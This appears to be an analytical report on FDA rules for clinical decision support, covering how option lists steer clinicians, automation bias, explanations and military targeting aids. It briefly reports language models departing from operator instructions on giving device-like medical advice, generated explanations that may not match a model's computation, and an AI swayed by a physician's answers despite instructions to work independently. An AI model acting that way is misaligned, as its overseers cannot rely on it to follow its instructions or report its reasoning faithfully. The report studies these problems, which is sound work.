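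The FDA's examples of software that meets Criterion 3 include sets of orders for a clinician to choose from, but the FDA does not say in those examples whether the software may tick one of the orders in advance. It says a list qualifies only if the maker does not intend it to replace or direct the professional's judgment, and it could argue that a ticked box is meant to direct. But its discussion of Criterion 3 gives no example of a list that fails for this reason, so a developer can't easily tell where the limit is.

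### Arranging the screen

A subtler way to steer a choice is to group some of the options. Tannenbaum, Doctor and colleagues (2015), in *Nudging Physician Prescription Decisions by Partitioning the Order Set*, gave 84 primary care providers around Chicago seven written cases of respiratory infection. The menus all offered the same treatments but differed in which ones they listed individually and which they grouped. Providers chose aggressive treatments, such as broad-spectrum antibiotics, 11.5 percentage points less often when the menu grouped them than when it listed them individually.

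Traeger and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of two behavioural 'nudging' interventions on management decisions*, tested a similar layout on 120 Australian general practitioners and found no effect. Each doctor saw four cases of back pain, with three guideline-supported options and three low-value ones. Listing the low-value options across the screen instead of down it barely changed the odds of choosing one (odds ratio 1.08, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.64). A drop as large as the one in Chicago would have meant an odds ratio of about 0.6, which is outside that interval. Grouping may work for antibiotics but not for back pain, or the Chicago result may have been partly due to chance.

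Hiding options behind one extra click worked better. Soon and colleagues also tested a screen that showed only the three recommended options, with the others behind a "click to see more options" message. Doctors chose at least one low-value option in 30% of cases with this screen, compared with 42.5% with the full list.

### Adding weak options

Consumer research has found that adding an inferior product to a pair can make people more likely to buy the product it most resembles, which is called the attraction effect. Schwartz and Chapman (1999), in *Are More Options Always Better?*, argued that this effect matters for physicians because they choose among competing drugs much as consumers choose among products. To test for it, they gave 40 internal medicine residents three patient cases.

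A much larger experiment found the effect in a different medical choice. In *Medical rationing choices of laypeople and clinicians are often illogical and inconsistent*, Heydari, Meyer and Chabris (2025) asked 1,256 clinicians which COVID-19 patient should get the only ventilator. Some chose between patients A and B, while others also saw patient D, who was worse off than B in both respects.

| Patient | Chance of survival with the ventilator | Life expectancy after survival | Chosen when D was absent | Chosen when D was present |
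|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 11 years | 63% | 54% |
| B | 21% | 15 years | 37% | 45% |
| D | 16% | 13 years | – | 1% |

Almost nobody chose D, but adding it raised B's share by eight percentage points. If drugs A and B are both reasonable and a developer prefers B, the developer could use the same effect by adding a third drug that is slightly worse than B on every measure.

The effect may be fragile. In a parallel experiment on laypeople, Heydari and colleagues found it for ventilators but not for doses of the drug remdesivir, although the figures for each patient were nearly the same. In *The Limits of Attraction*, Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014) report 19 studies with products that people could see or experience directly. They found attraction effects only when numbers described the options. Clinical software often describes options with numbers, such as response rates and risks,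 so the effect may be more likely to appear there than in a shop.

### A list that works like a directive

These techniques can be combined. Suppose a program is choosing among three drugs for a patient. It estimates that drug A works for 80% of similar patients, drug B for 60%, and drug C for 55% with more side effects than A. One version of the program displays only A. The other ranks all three, ticks the box next to A, and puts B and C behind a button marked "2 more options".

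| | Single recommendation | Option list |
|---|---|---|
| Visible when the screen opens | Drug A | Drug A |
| To prescribe A | One click | One click |
| To see B | Look it up elsewhere | One click |
| To prescribe B | Start a new order | Open the list, untick A, tick B, confirm |
| Can it meet Criterion 3? | No | Yes, unless the FDA decides that it is meant to direct |

A physician in a hurry clicks A on either screen. If the patient takes another drug that reacts badly with A, and the record doesn't mention it, the result is the same bad prescription. The list does help a physician who has doubts, because B is easy to find. Soon and colleagues' result suggests that some physicians would open B.

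If A is the only clinically appropriate drug, developers no longer need this design, because the FDA's 2026 enforcement discretion covers a program that displays only A. If B is also appropriate, a program that displays only A is still subject to enforcement, while the screen with the hidden options may not be a device at all. The rule therefore gives developers a reason to disguise a directive as a list mainly when the physician has a real choice to make.

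Physicians use lists to steer patients' choices. *Generating the perception of choice* analyzes a recorded consultation in which a neurologist tells a patient with an unexpected test result that there are two options, doing nothing or investigating further. The neurologist then recommends investigating and moves on without giving the patient a chance to answer.

### When there is only one good option

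Critics of the 2022 rule had the opposite complaint, that it led developers to pad lists with options that guidelines advise against, such as a newer anticoagulant for a patient with a mechanical heart valve. They could have added that a filler option can affect the decision even if no one picks it. If the attraction effect applies to drugs, a poor second option makes the first look better, and a rule meant to reduce deference to the program's first choice could increase it. More deference would do little harm to the typical patient, for whom the first choice is right, but it would be worse for the exceptional patient whose record lacks the fact that rules that choice out.

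Extra options can also change decisions in ways that are hard to predict. In a well-known experiment by Redelmeier and Shafir, physicians offered two alternatives instead of one became more likely to keep their existing plan. A later study failed to replicate that result, and the trial by Altinger and colleagues, designed partly to recheck it, found the reverse. A regulator that requires a second option can't assume that it will make physicians more independent, or know in which direction it will shift their decisions.

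### Chatbots and the device boundary

A rule about the number of options is easiest to apply when the developer decides how many to show, but with a chatbot, the user largely decides. A physician who asks a language model what could be causing a patient's fever may get ten diagnoses, while a physician who asks for the most likely cause gets one.

*Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2025) tested whether instructions could keep a model on the non-device side of the boundary. The researchers told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that they were decision support tools in a physician's office without FDA authorization, and that they could support a professional's decision but not give a specific diagnosis, treatment or directive, especially in an emergency. They then asked each model about preventive care, followed by an emergency such as a stroke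 or an opioid overdose, and finally added a plea from a desperate intern who didn't know what to do. They ran this sequence five times in each of five clinical settings, which gave 25 responses per model to each request. They repeated the test with 48 examples from the FDA's guidance added to the instructions.

| Request | GPT-4: device-like responses | Llama-3: device-like responses |
|---|---|---|
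| Preventive care | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 52% |
| Intern's plea, basic instructions | 80% | 36% |
| Intern's plea, with 48 examples | 68% | 76% |

The zeros for preventive care count only the final text. With the basic instructions, Llama-3 at first gave device-like advice in one of five family medicine responses and three of five psychiatry responses, then replaced it with a refusal. In the emergencies, the 48 examples did not change the overall rates.

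These results are better evidence about urgency than about the number of options. A model that listed three emergency treatments would also have failed, because the decision was time-critical. The preventive care questions came closer to testing the rule about options, and both models eventually complied on those. Weissman and colleagues judged all of the models' suggestions clinically appropriate. In the emergencies, a model that obeyed its instructions would have withheld such advice, including steps that a bystander can take, such as giving naloxone for an overdose.

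Both models date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a replication with newer ones. A current model might follow the instructions more reliably, but someone would still have to decide what the instructions should be when the user wants a single answer.

Whether the law treats software as a medical device depends first on what its maker intends it for. Weissman and colleagues explain that the FDA does not regulate most language models because their makers say they are not for medical advice. Penn LDI's *How AI's Growing Role in Nursing Raises Questions About Safety* reports that health care providers are nevertheless adopting them for clinical decisions at a growing rate. A disclaimer matters less when the product is built for health questions. Martin and Peile (2026) argue that ChatGPT Health, a consumer chatbot, is already an unregulated medical device because its intended use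 includes diagnosis from symptoms. It fails Criterion 3 however many options it lists, because it advises patients.

European law relies less on the form of the answer than the FDA's rule does. According to *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment falls by default into Class IIa, one of the EU's risk classes for devices, and into a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A chatbot made for that purpose would be a device whether it named one drug or five. The paper describes a remaining difficulty, which is that the law uses intended purpose to distinguish informing a decision from driving it, while AI's influence depends on how people behave.

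A developer that wants a clinical chatbot to meet Criterion 3 could make it always give at least two options. The physician would then ask which one it would choose. If the chatbot answers, it has given a single output, which the FDA's 2026 enforcement discretion does not cover when several of the options were appropriate. If it refuses, the physician can take the first option on the list or ask a general-purpose chatbot that has no such restriction. Weissman and colleagues suggest that regulators may need a way to authorize general decision support without tying it to a specific use, perhaps by assessing the company instead of each product. They acknowledge that this would give uncertain guarantees of clinical effectiveness and safety.

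## Can users independently review the basis of a recommendation?

Clinicians can review the basis of many recommendations, but there is little evidence from trials that explanations help them reject wrong advice. An explanation usually makes people somewhat more likely to follow correct advice but has little effect on whether they follow wrong advice. This has mattered more since January 2026, when the FDA began allowing some programs that give only one recommendation to be sold without its review. Criterion 4 is the main protection against over-reliance on those programs.

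### What the FDA recommends

To meet Criterion 4, the FDA recommends that developers tell users:

- what the software is for, which professionals should use it and for which patients
- what medical information it needs, how to obtain it, why it is relevant and how good the data must be
- how the method works, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies, all in plain language
- the relevant facts about the individual patient, including any missing, corrupted or unexpected input

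Developers can put the first three in the labeling, but the fourth has to appear in the software's output. The FDA expects an adequate explanation even if the algorithm is complex or proprietary.

The FDA's fullest example is a program for end-stage kidney disease. It takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographics from the patient's record and lists treatment options from practice guidelines. The decision is not urgent, and the clinicians it is meant for have the time and training to understand the guidelines. The developer identifies the inputs, explains how it built and validated the algorithm, and names the guidelines, which describe the studies behind their advice. For each patient, the program shows how the record matches the guidelines' criteria and whether any expected information was missing. If it lists a transplant as an option but reports a missing laboratory result,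 the physician can look up which criterion depends on that result and order the test before discussing a transplant with the patient.

A program that lists follow-up options after a mammogram fails Criterion 4, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites and discloses its overall performance. It fails because the clinician cannot tell what information the program takes from the record, which variables influenced the list, or whether the training data included enough patients like the one being treated.

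A notice about missing data works only for gaps that the software can detect. In the invented antibiotic case, the patient's record lacks a recent stay at another hospital. The program has no empty field to report, so it gives no warning. If the description of the program's inputs specifies that they include stays at this hospital only, a physician who has heard about the other stay can still see that the recommendation does not account for it.

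The 2026 guidance also advises developers to avoid "information overload" by putting the most relevant information first and making further detail available. This advice is sensible, since few physicians would read a full validation report before each prescription. But the physician Lazarus doubted that his busy colleagues would click through layered explanations of this kind.

### Why urgent uses fail

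Software for a time-critical decision fails Criterion 4 even if it explains its advice well, because the FDA considers the clinician unlikely to have enough time to review the basis of the advice. One of the FDA's examples is a program that applies a stroke triage algorithm to a radiologist's written findings and other information from admission, then indicates whether to transfer the patient to a major stroke center. The FDA makes no exception for algorithms that are quick to check, such as a short points score that a clinician could add up in under a minute. Conversely, it assumes that the intended users of its non-urgent examples have enough time, although a physician with a full waiting room may have only a few minutes per patient. Whether a clinician can review advice depends on both how long the review takes and how soon the decision is due, but the FDA's rule on urgency is based only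 on the deadline.

### Sources, reasoning and track record

A clinician reviewing a recommendation might check its sources, the reasoning that applies them to the patient, or the system's track record. The FDA's recommendations address all three. A program that applies a guideline can easily provide its sources and reasoning, but a complex learned model, such as a language model, can reliably provide only a track record.

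| What the clinician checks | Program that applies a guideline | Complex learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | The guideline and the studies behind it | A description of the training data; sometimes citations, which may not be what produced the answer |
| Reasoning in this case | The criteria that the patient meets | A generated explanation, which may not match the model's computation |
| Track record | Results of validation studies | Results of validation studies |

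Spitzer and colleagues, who ran the radiology trial, acknowledge that researchers have found explanations to be unfaithful to a model's decision process. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, warns that most explanation methods make a system look more interpretable than it is. An unfaithful explanation can still be useful. If a language model argues that a drug is unsafe because of the patient's kidney function, the physician can check the test result and the drug's label, regardless of how the model produced its answer. But checking that argument may not reveal an error that led to the recommendation. The FDA does not say whether a generated explanation has to match the model's computation.

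A track record is limited in a different way, because it describes an average. A physician who knows that a program is right for 95% of patients still has to work out whether this patient is among the other 5%.

People also make poor use of track records. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each judged 21 AI recommendations and learned after each one whether it had been correct. The AI was wrong in 11 of the 21 cases, yet participants accepted half of its wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, so they seem to have had doubts that they did not act on. Most were nurses, who do not usually make diagnoses, so physicians might do better.

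The physicians in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026) also had trouble learning from results. An AI classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Although the recoveries the physicians observed showed that this classification made no difference, they kept giving the treatment more often to those patients, even in an experiment where it worked for nobody.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

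The best-known test is a 2023 JAMA trial by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues. They showed 457 hospital clinicians written cases of respiratory failure with chest X-rays and a model's ratings for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the areas the model had relied on. The researchers had deliberately biased some models. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one model rated pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density, instead of the lungs. The heat maps made little difference, although Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had expected clinicians to notice such obvious flaws and disregard the model.

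Two newer experiments used explanations in words. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared advice with and without these explanations. The radiology trial by Spitzer and colleagues allows the same comparison for a single diagnosis.

| Study | Right advice, no explanation | Right advice, explanation | Wrong advice, no explanation | Wrong advice, explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabbour and colleagues (change in accuracy; "wrong" means a biased model) | +2.9 points | +4.4 points | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |
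| *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* | 69.9% followed it | 74.6% followed it | 40.0% corrected it | 37.7% corrected it |
| Spitzer and colleagues | 81–90% followed it | 91–94% followed it | 25–31% followed it | 30% followed it |

Explanations did not clearly help people resist wrong advice in any of the three studies. In the JAMA trial, they recovered only about two of the 11 points lost because of the biased models, which was not a significant improvement.

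Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify errors. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with a list of five diagnoses, but not when it is compared with a single diagnosis, which misled radiologists about as often as the step-by-step reasoning did. Radiologists also followed a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it was wrong (94.0%) than when it was right (90.8%). They may have judged the diagnosis against their own knowledge and paid less attention to the reasoning. The model was wrong in only four cases in the step-by-step format, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

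Citations have a similar drawback, because a real study can appear to support a conclusion that does not fit the patient. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 physicians made 736 decisions, some of them with a language model called CORA that cites its sources. When a physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, the physician switched 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician gave up the correct answer 35.4% of the time. Physicians who thought that the citations supported CORA's answer were more likely to accept it, whether it was right or wrong.

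Expertise may make explanations safer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on diagnosing skin conditions in which explanations, including some written by language models, increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. But the paper also reports that almost every type of explanation researchers have tested changes how much clinicians rely on advice without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

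If a program is usually right, explanations that lead clinicians to follow it more often will still improve their average accuracy, which may explain part of the gain in the radiology trial. But Criterion 4 exists so that professionals can rely on their own judgment, and greater agreement with the program is weak evidence that they are doing so.

### Physicians trained to question the advice

Training clinicians in how language models fail might lead them to check the models' output more carefully. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial in Pakistan of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary medical resources. For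 half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include the cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the two groups did equally well on those, the errors lowered reasoning scores by about 28 points in the cases where they occurred. Using the AI was optional, but about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician.

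The trial compared physicians given bad advice with physicians given good advice, and had no group working without advice. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the help that good advice provided, and physicians working alone might have scored no better on the hard cases than those given bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that, in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, wrong AI recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below a baseline without AI. The Pakistani trial also had no untrained group, so it does not show that the course was useless. In an earlier experiment, teaching students about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed.

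### The cost of checking

If checking a recommendation takes as long as making the decision unaided, a physician saves time only by not checking, and so has a strong reason not to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that users become more likely to defer to an algorithm as its output gets harder to verify. Few studies directly measure how long checking takes.

Suppose a physician takes four minutes to choose a drug without a program, and four minutes to check a program's choice thoroughly. A physician who checks every recommendation saves no time by using the program. If checking reveals every error, the physician finds an average of one error per 40 minutes of checking when the program is right 90% of the time, and one per 200 minutes when it is right 98% of the time. As the software improves, each check is less likely to find an error, so even a conscientious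 physician may reasonably decide that the time is better spent with patients.

If the program shows which guideline criteria the patient meets, and the physician can confirm them in 30 seconds, finding an error with the 98% program takes only 25 minutes on average. This supports the design of the kidney program, which puts the patient's details next to the criteria. Similarly, the FDA's example of a program that ranks chemotherapy drugs identifies the full reports of the clinical studies behind the ranking and summarizes each study's strength, including the number of patients and whether the researchers randomized them. An oncologist can read the summaries during an appointment and turn to the full reports if a case is doubtful.

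However, a quick check can miss errors that a thorough one would find. A physician can confirm that a patient meets the listed criteria without asking whether the guideline applies to that patient.

### Judging before seeing the advice

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides remedies for over-reliance into two groups. One helps people understand the system better, through explanations or signs of how certain it is. The other makes them consider the evidence themselves, for example by asking for their judgment before they see the system's.

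In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, published in 2026 by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 70 US physicians worked on written cases with a customized version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered first and could then revise. In both groups, the AI also summarized where it and the physician agreed and disagreed.

Physicians who answered first scored 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. Those who saw the analysis first scored 85%. The three-point difference between the groups was not significant, and the trial had only enough participants to detect a difference of about ten points. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the analysis first did 8.9 points better (p = 0.026). Asking physicians to answer first may thus lower their scores when the AI is usually right, as it was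 here. The trial included no deliberate errors, so we can't tell from it how well answering first protects against bad advice. The physicians who used CORA had also answered first, and they still abandoned about a third of their correct answers when CORA was wrong.

The trial also revealed an unexpected problem with asking the physician first. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues found that the AI's own list contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 3% of cases when the AI had answered first, but in 48% when it had already received the physician's answers. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyze each case independently, but the physician's views seem to have influenced it. A physician might mistake this agreement for an independent second opinion. Developers could avoid the problem by having the software complete its analysis before it receives the physician's,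 and show it only after the physician has answered.

Physicians who answered first took 57 seconds longer per case than the other group (688 seconds against 631), but the difference was not statistically significant. When the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions, the difference rose to 92 seconds and became significant. Physicians can spend an extra minute and a half on a difficult diagnosis, but not on every routine prescription.

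### Showing when the system is unsure

A confidence display can direct clinicians' attention to doubtful recommendations, whereas with explanations they have to examine every one. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases using recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a confidence rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, yellow or green light. Three language models from different families produced the ratings. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

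This is the most encouraging result among the recent trials. A possible reason is that the light reduces the time physicians need to find each error. Suppose a program is right 98% of the time, and the light marks 10 of 100 recommendations as doubtful, including both wrong ones. A physician who spends four minutes checking each marked recommendation finds an error every 20 minutes on average, compared with every 200 minutes if she checks all 100.

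The benefit depends on how accurately the light flags errors. The researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's answers, and other language models may catch such errors more easily than mistakes they would make themselves. When all the models share a mistake, the light would probably be green, and physicians might then trust the advice more than they would with no light. The trial also combined the benchmark figure with the case-by-case ratings, so it cannot show which of them helped. In Benk and Miller's experiment, by contrast, showing signs of uncertainty with an explanation did not make people more cautious.

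The FDA takes more interest in such measures for software it regulates. Henry and Forton (2026) write in *FDA’s Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions* that, under a January 2025 draft guidance, manufacturers of AI-enabled devices will need to consider measures such as displaying confidence levels and making users check the output when confidence is low. Manufacturers should also test whether users recognize when to override the output. In its guidance on non-device CDS, the FDA does not ask for confidence levels. A developer can therefore avoid device regulation by providing explanations but not the kind of signal that has done more to help users reject wrong advice.

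### Is it enough that review is possible?

Criterion 4 can fairly be read to require only that the maker intend to make review possible, not that clinicians carry it out. Evidence about how clinicians behave does not refute this reading. The Clinical Decision Support Coalition argued that if clinicians don't review the basis of a recommendation, any mistake is a matter for a state medical board. But under this reading, the criterion gives patients little protection unless clinicians do the review.

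Some of the strongest evidence that users often don't independently review the basis of a recommendation comes from mammography. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

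| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists had the mammogram and the training to read it, so they could have checked every suggestion against it. Even the most experienced rated fewer than half of the images correctly when the suggestion was wrong. These figures may overstate the problem in practice, because 30% of the later suggestions were wrong and the earlier ones had built up trust. They also don't include a baseline for accuracy on the same images without AI.

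Reviewing a recommendation does seem to protect users from acting on a wrong one. In the simulated space capsule described by Manzey and colleagues, few participants who opened all the necessary readings acted on a wrong diagnosis. To secure this protection, a regulator could ask developers to show that typical users detect planted errors in a realistic setting, with the time they would normally have. This would test whether users actually review the advice, but it would go beyond the statute, which requires only that the software be intended to let them do so.

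Someone other than the treating clinician can also do part of the review. Before buying a program, a hospital committee could read its labeling and reject it if the developer had tested it on patients very different from the hospital's own. The committee would have more time than a physician between appointments, and its review would cover every later use. But only someone who knows the patient can catch an error that depends on that patient's record, such as the missing hospital stay.

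## How do military decision aids present choices, and what rules apply to them?

Military decision aids are programs that give commanders or their staffs assessments, target nominations, plans or recommended actions. Some propose one target at a time, and others rank weapons for a target or draw up several complete plans. Some air defense systems go further and fire unless a person stops them. No binding US rule sets how many options these aids must show. The main US directive on autonomy covers weapons and does not cover most software that only advises.

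| Kind of aid | What the user sees | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Target nomination | An object or place that the software has marked | Accepts or rejects it |
| Weapon-target pairing | Weapons that could strike a target, often ranked | Picks one |
| Plan generation | Several complete plans | Selects, combines or rejects them |
| Automatic air defense | An aircraft or missile that the system is about to engage | Stops the launch or lets it happen |

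### Target nominations

The best-known American system is Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone footage. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which was built by Palantir and combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map. The software marks objects it classifies as, for example, rocket launchers. If an analyst agrees with the classification, the object becomes a nominated target, and other people check it and choose a weapon.

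In *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (2024), Bloomberg's Katrina Manson reported that a US Army targeting officer thought he could sign off on 80 targets an hour with Maven, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. He described the work as "Accept. Accept. Accept." She also reported that people identified a tank correctly 84% of the time, while Maven's algorithms did so about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow. Those figures are old and image recognition has improved, but better software also makes it more tempting to approve each target quickly.

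The pace rose further in the war on Iran that began in February 2026. In November 2026, Newsweek reported that Maven had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and had presumably prepared some of the targets before the war, so the average doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular target.

A nomination can also be a score. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a person before approving a strike. The Israeli military replied that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

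A longer list of nominated targets does not necessarily give an officer more of a choice, because the officer may approve all of them. A physician who sees three drugs, by comparison, usually prescribes one of them.

### Weapon pairings and machine-made plans

Some military decision aids help a force choose weapons for its targets. The Tomahawk experiment that the FDA cites tested an early one, a printed grid of missiles and targets. In July 2025, the US Air Force tested a much faster one in DASH-2, a two-week experiment in Las Vegas.

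According to Breaking Defense (2025), a general on the project said that human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three courses of action for striking a set of targets with a given set of aircraft and weapons, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds. The general also said that not all the AI-generated plans would have worked.

The Department of War (the current administration's name for the Defense Department) reported that two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. It said the software was about as accurate as people, and that one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that the tools also produced made-up information.

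Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 per problem. An officer who took two minutes to check each one would need ten hours for a single problem. Software that produces this many options therefore has to discard or rank most of them before a commander sees any, and the commander's short list depends on how it does so.

A later experiment, DASH-3, tested complete plans that took account of risk, fuel, timing and routes. U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives these results:

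| | Time to produce courses of action | Share viable and tactically valid |
|---|---|---|
| AI tools | Under one minute | 97% for the best tool |
| People | About 19 minutes | 48% |

This comparison favors the software because it sets the best tool against typical human performance. Even so, if a staff's plans were viable 48% of the time, a set of three would contain fewer than one and a half workable plans on average, so about half of the commander's apparent options would be unworkable.

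Language models can present plans in conversation. In a 2023 demonstration video, Palantir showed an operator asking a chat tool for three ways to attack an enemy tank. The tool offered an aircraft, long-range artillery and a ground team with anti-tank missiles, and the operator sent all three to the commander. The operator could as easily have asked for only the best option.

### What planning doctrine asks of a staff

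American commanders were choosing among several options long before this software existed. A course of action is one complete candidate plan that a staff puts before a commander. Joint Publication 5-0, the US manual for joint planning, sets five tests for one:

- it must be adequate, meaning that it would accomplish the mission
- it must be feasible with the time, forces and supplies available
- it must be acceptable, with a likely gain that justifies the cost and risk
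- it must be distinguishable from the other courses of action
- it must be complete, covering who does what, when, where, why and how

A commander's staff develops several plans, tests each one against the enemy's likely reactions in a wargame, and compares them on criteria such as speed and expected losses. It then recommends one to the commander, who can accept it, choose another, combine parts of several, or ask the staff for more work. The commander therefore chooses from a list with one option marked as best, much like a prioritized list in medical software.

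In a well-known failure of this process, the staff settles on a favorite early and adds weak alternatives to make up the number. The Army's 1997 planning manual, FM 101-5, warned staffs against presenting one good course of action among several "throwaway" ones.

Suppose a staff wants to cross a river in the north. It adds a second plan that needs more fuel than the unit has, and a third that is the same northern crossing an hour later. Both fail the manual's tests because the second plan isn't feasible and the third isn't distinguishable from the first. But a southern crossing with somewhat higher expected losses might pass all five tests even if the staff included it only so that the northern plan would win, because the tests don't check whether the staff took a plan seriously.

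Some critics of the doctrine doubt that commanders need several plans. In *A Recognitional Planning Model* (1999), John Schmitt and Gary Klein argued that experienced commanders usually recognize a workable plan quickly, and that staffs should develop and test that plan instead of spending their time on alternatives. Army doctrine does allow a commander to direct the staff to work on a single course of action when time is short. That option comes from the person responsible for the decision, so there is no risk that the commander will defer to a machine.

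Planning software could make throwaway options rarer, because it has no stake in which plan is chosen and can explore plans that a tired staff would skip. But it could also make them more common, since a staff can use it to quickly generate two more plans just to fill a slide.

### Air defense that fires unless someone objects

Missile defense leaves much less time. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis both track aircraft and missiles by radar, identify threats and guide interceptors toward them. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared how the two services use these systems. The systems work in similar ways, and each has several settings.

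| Setting | What the system does | What the crew does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Shows a radar track and data about it | Decides whether it is friendly or hostile |
| Automatic identification | Labels the track as friendly, unknown or hostile | Can question the label |
| Semi-automatic engagement | Identifies threats and alerts the crew | Gives the order to fire |
| Automatic engagement | Fires at threats that meet set conditions | Can halt the engagement |

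Automatic engagement is level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, with the ten-second veto that Cummings described for Patriot crews.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and killed three aviators. In a third incident, an American pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 summary of its inquiry, the Patriot system classified the Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile, and the aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

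The crew's training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves so little time, and Kahn and colleagues report criticism that the training consisted of rote drills and gave soldiers little practice in judgment. In some of the incidents, however, the system was in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified aircraft. That person formally made the decision, but in practice approved one the computer had already made.

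In 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and blamed human and technical failures, including the system's displays and software. It also noted that there had been few real threats. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy missiles. At that ratio, a system that misidentified one sortie in 10,000 would wrongly flag about four friendly aircraft for every nine missiles. Automatic fire makes sense during a heavy missile attack, but it was poorly suited to airspace where most aircraft were friendly.

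The Navy trained Aegis crews to doubt their equipment. Several sailors take part in identifying a track, even when the system can do it alone, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from foe might malfunction. But in 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis worked correctly and showed the aircraft climbing. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported that it was descending and mistook it for a fighter.

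These cases show that over-reliance depends on doctrine and training as well as on the display, but they are not a fair test of the two approaches because they come from different wars and involved different threats. A longer list of options would have helped the Patriot crew little, because they needed a reason to doubt the label on the track or permission to wait.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, a US strike hit a girls' school in Minab. A UN mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). At least 123 of the dead were children.

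Most public information about the cause comes from the press. Bloomberg reported in September that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. It also blamed outdated intelligence and old satellite images, according to a summary in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, *Провал разведки и технологий* (Калинин, 2026). According to Newsweek, press reports citing US officials also blamed ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

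Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, Outlook India reported in September. Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic made the language model that Maven reportedly used at the time, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what role, if any, the model had played in this one. Retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. A human decision would not settle whether AI contributed, because a human also confirmed some of the Patriot attacks in 2003.

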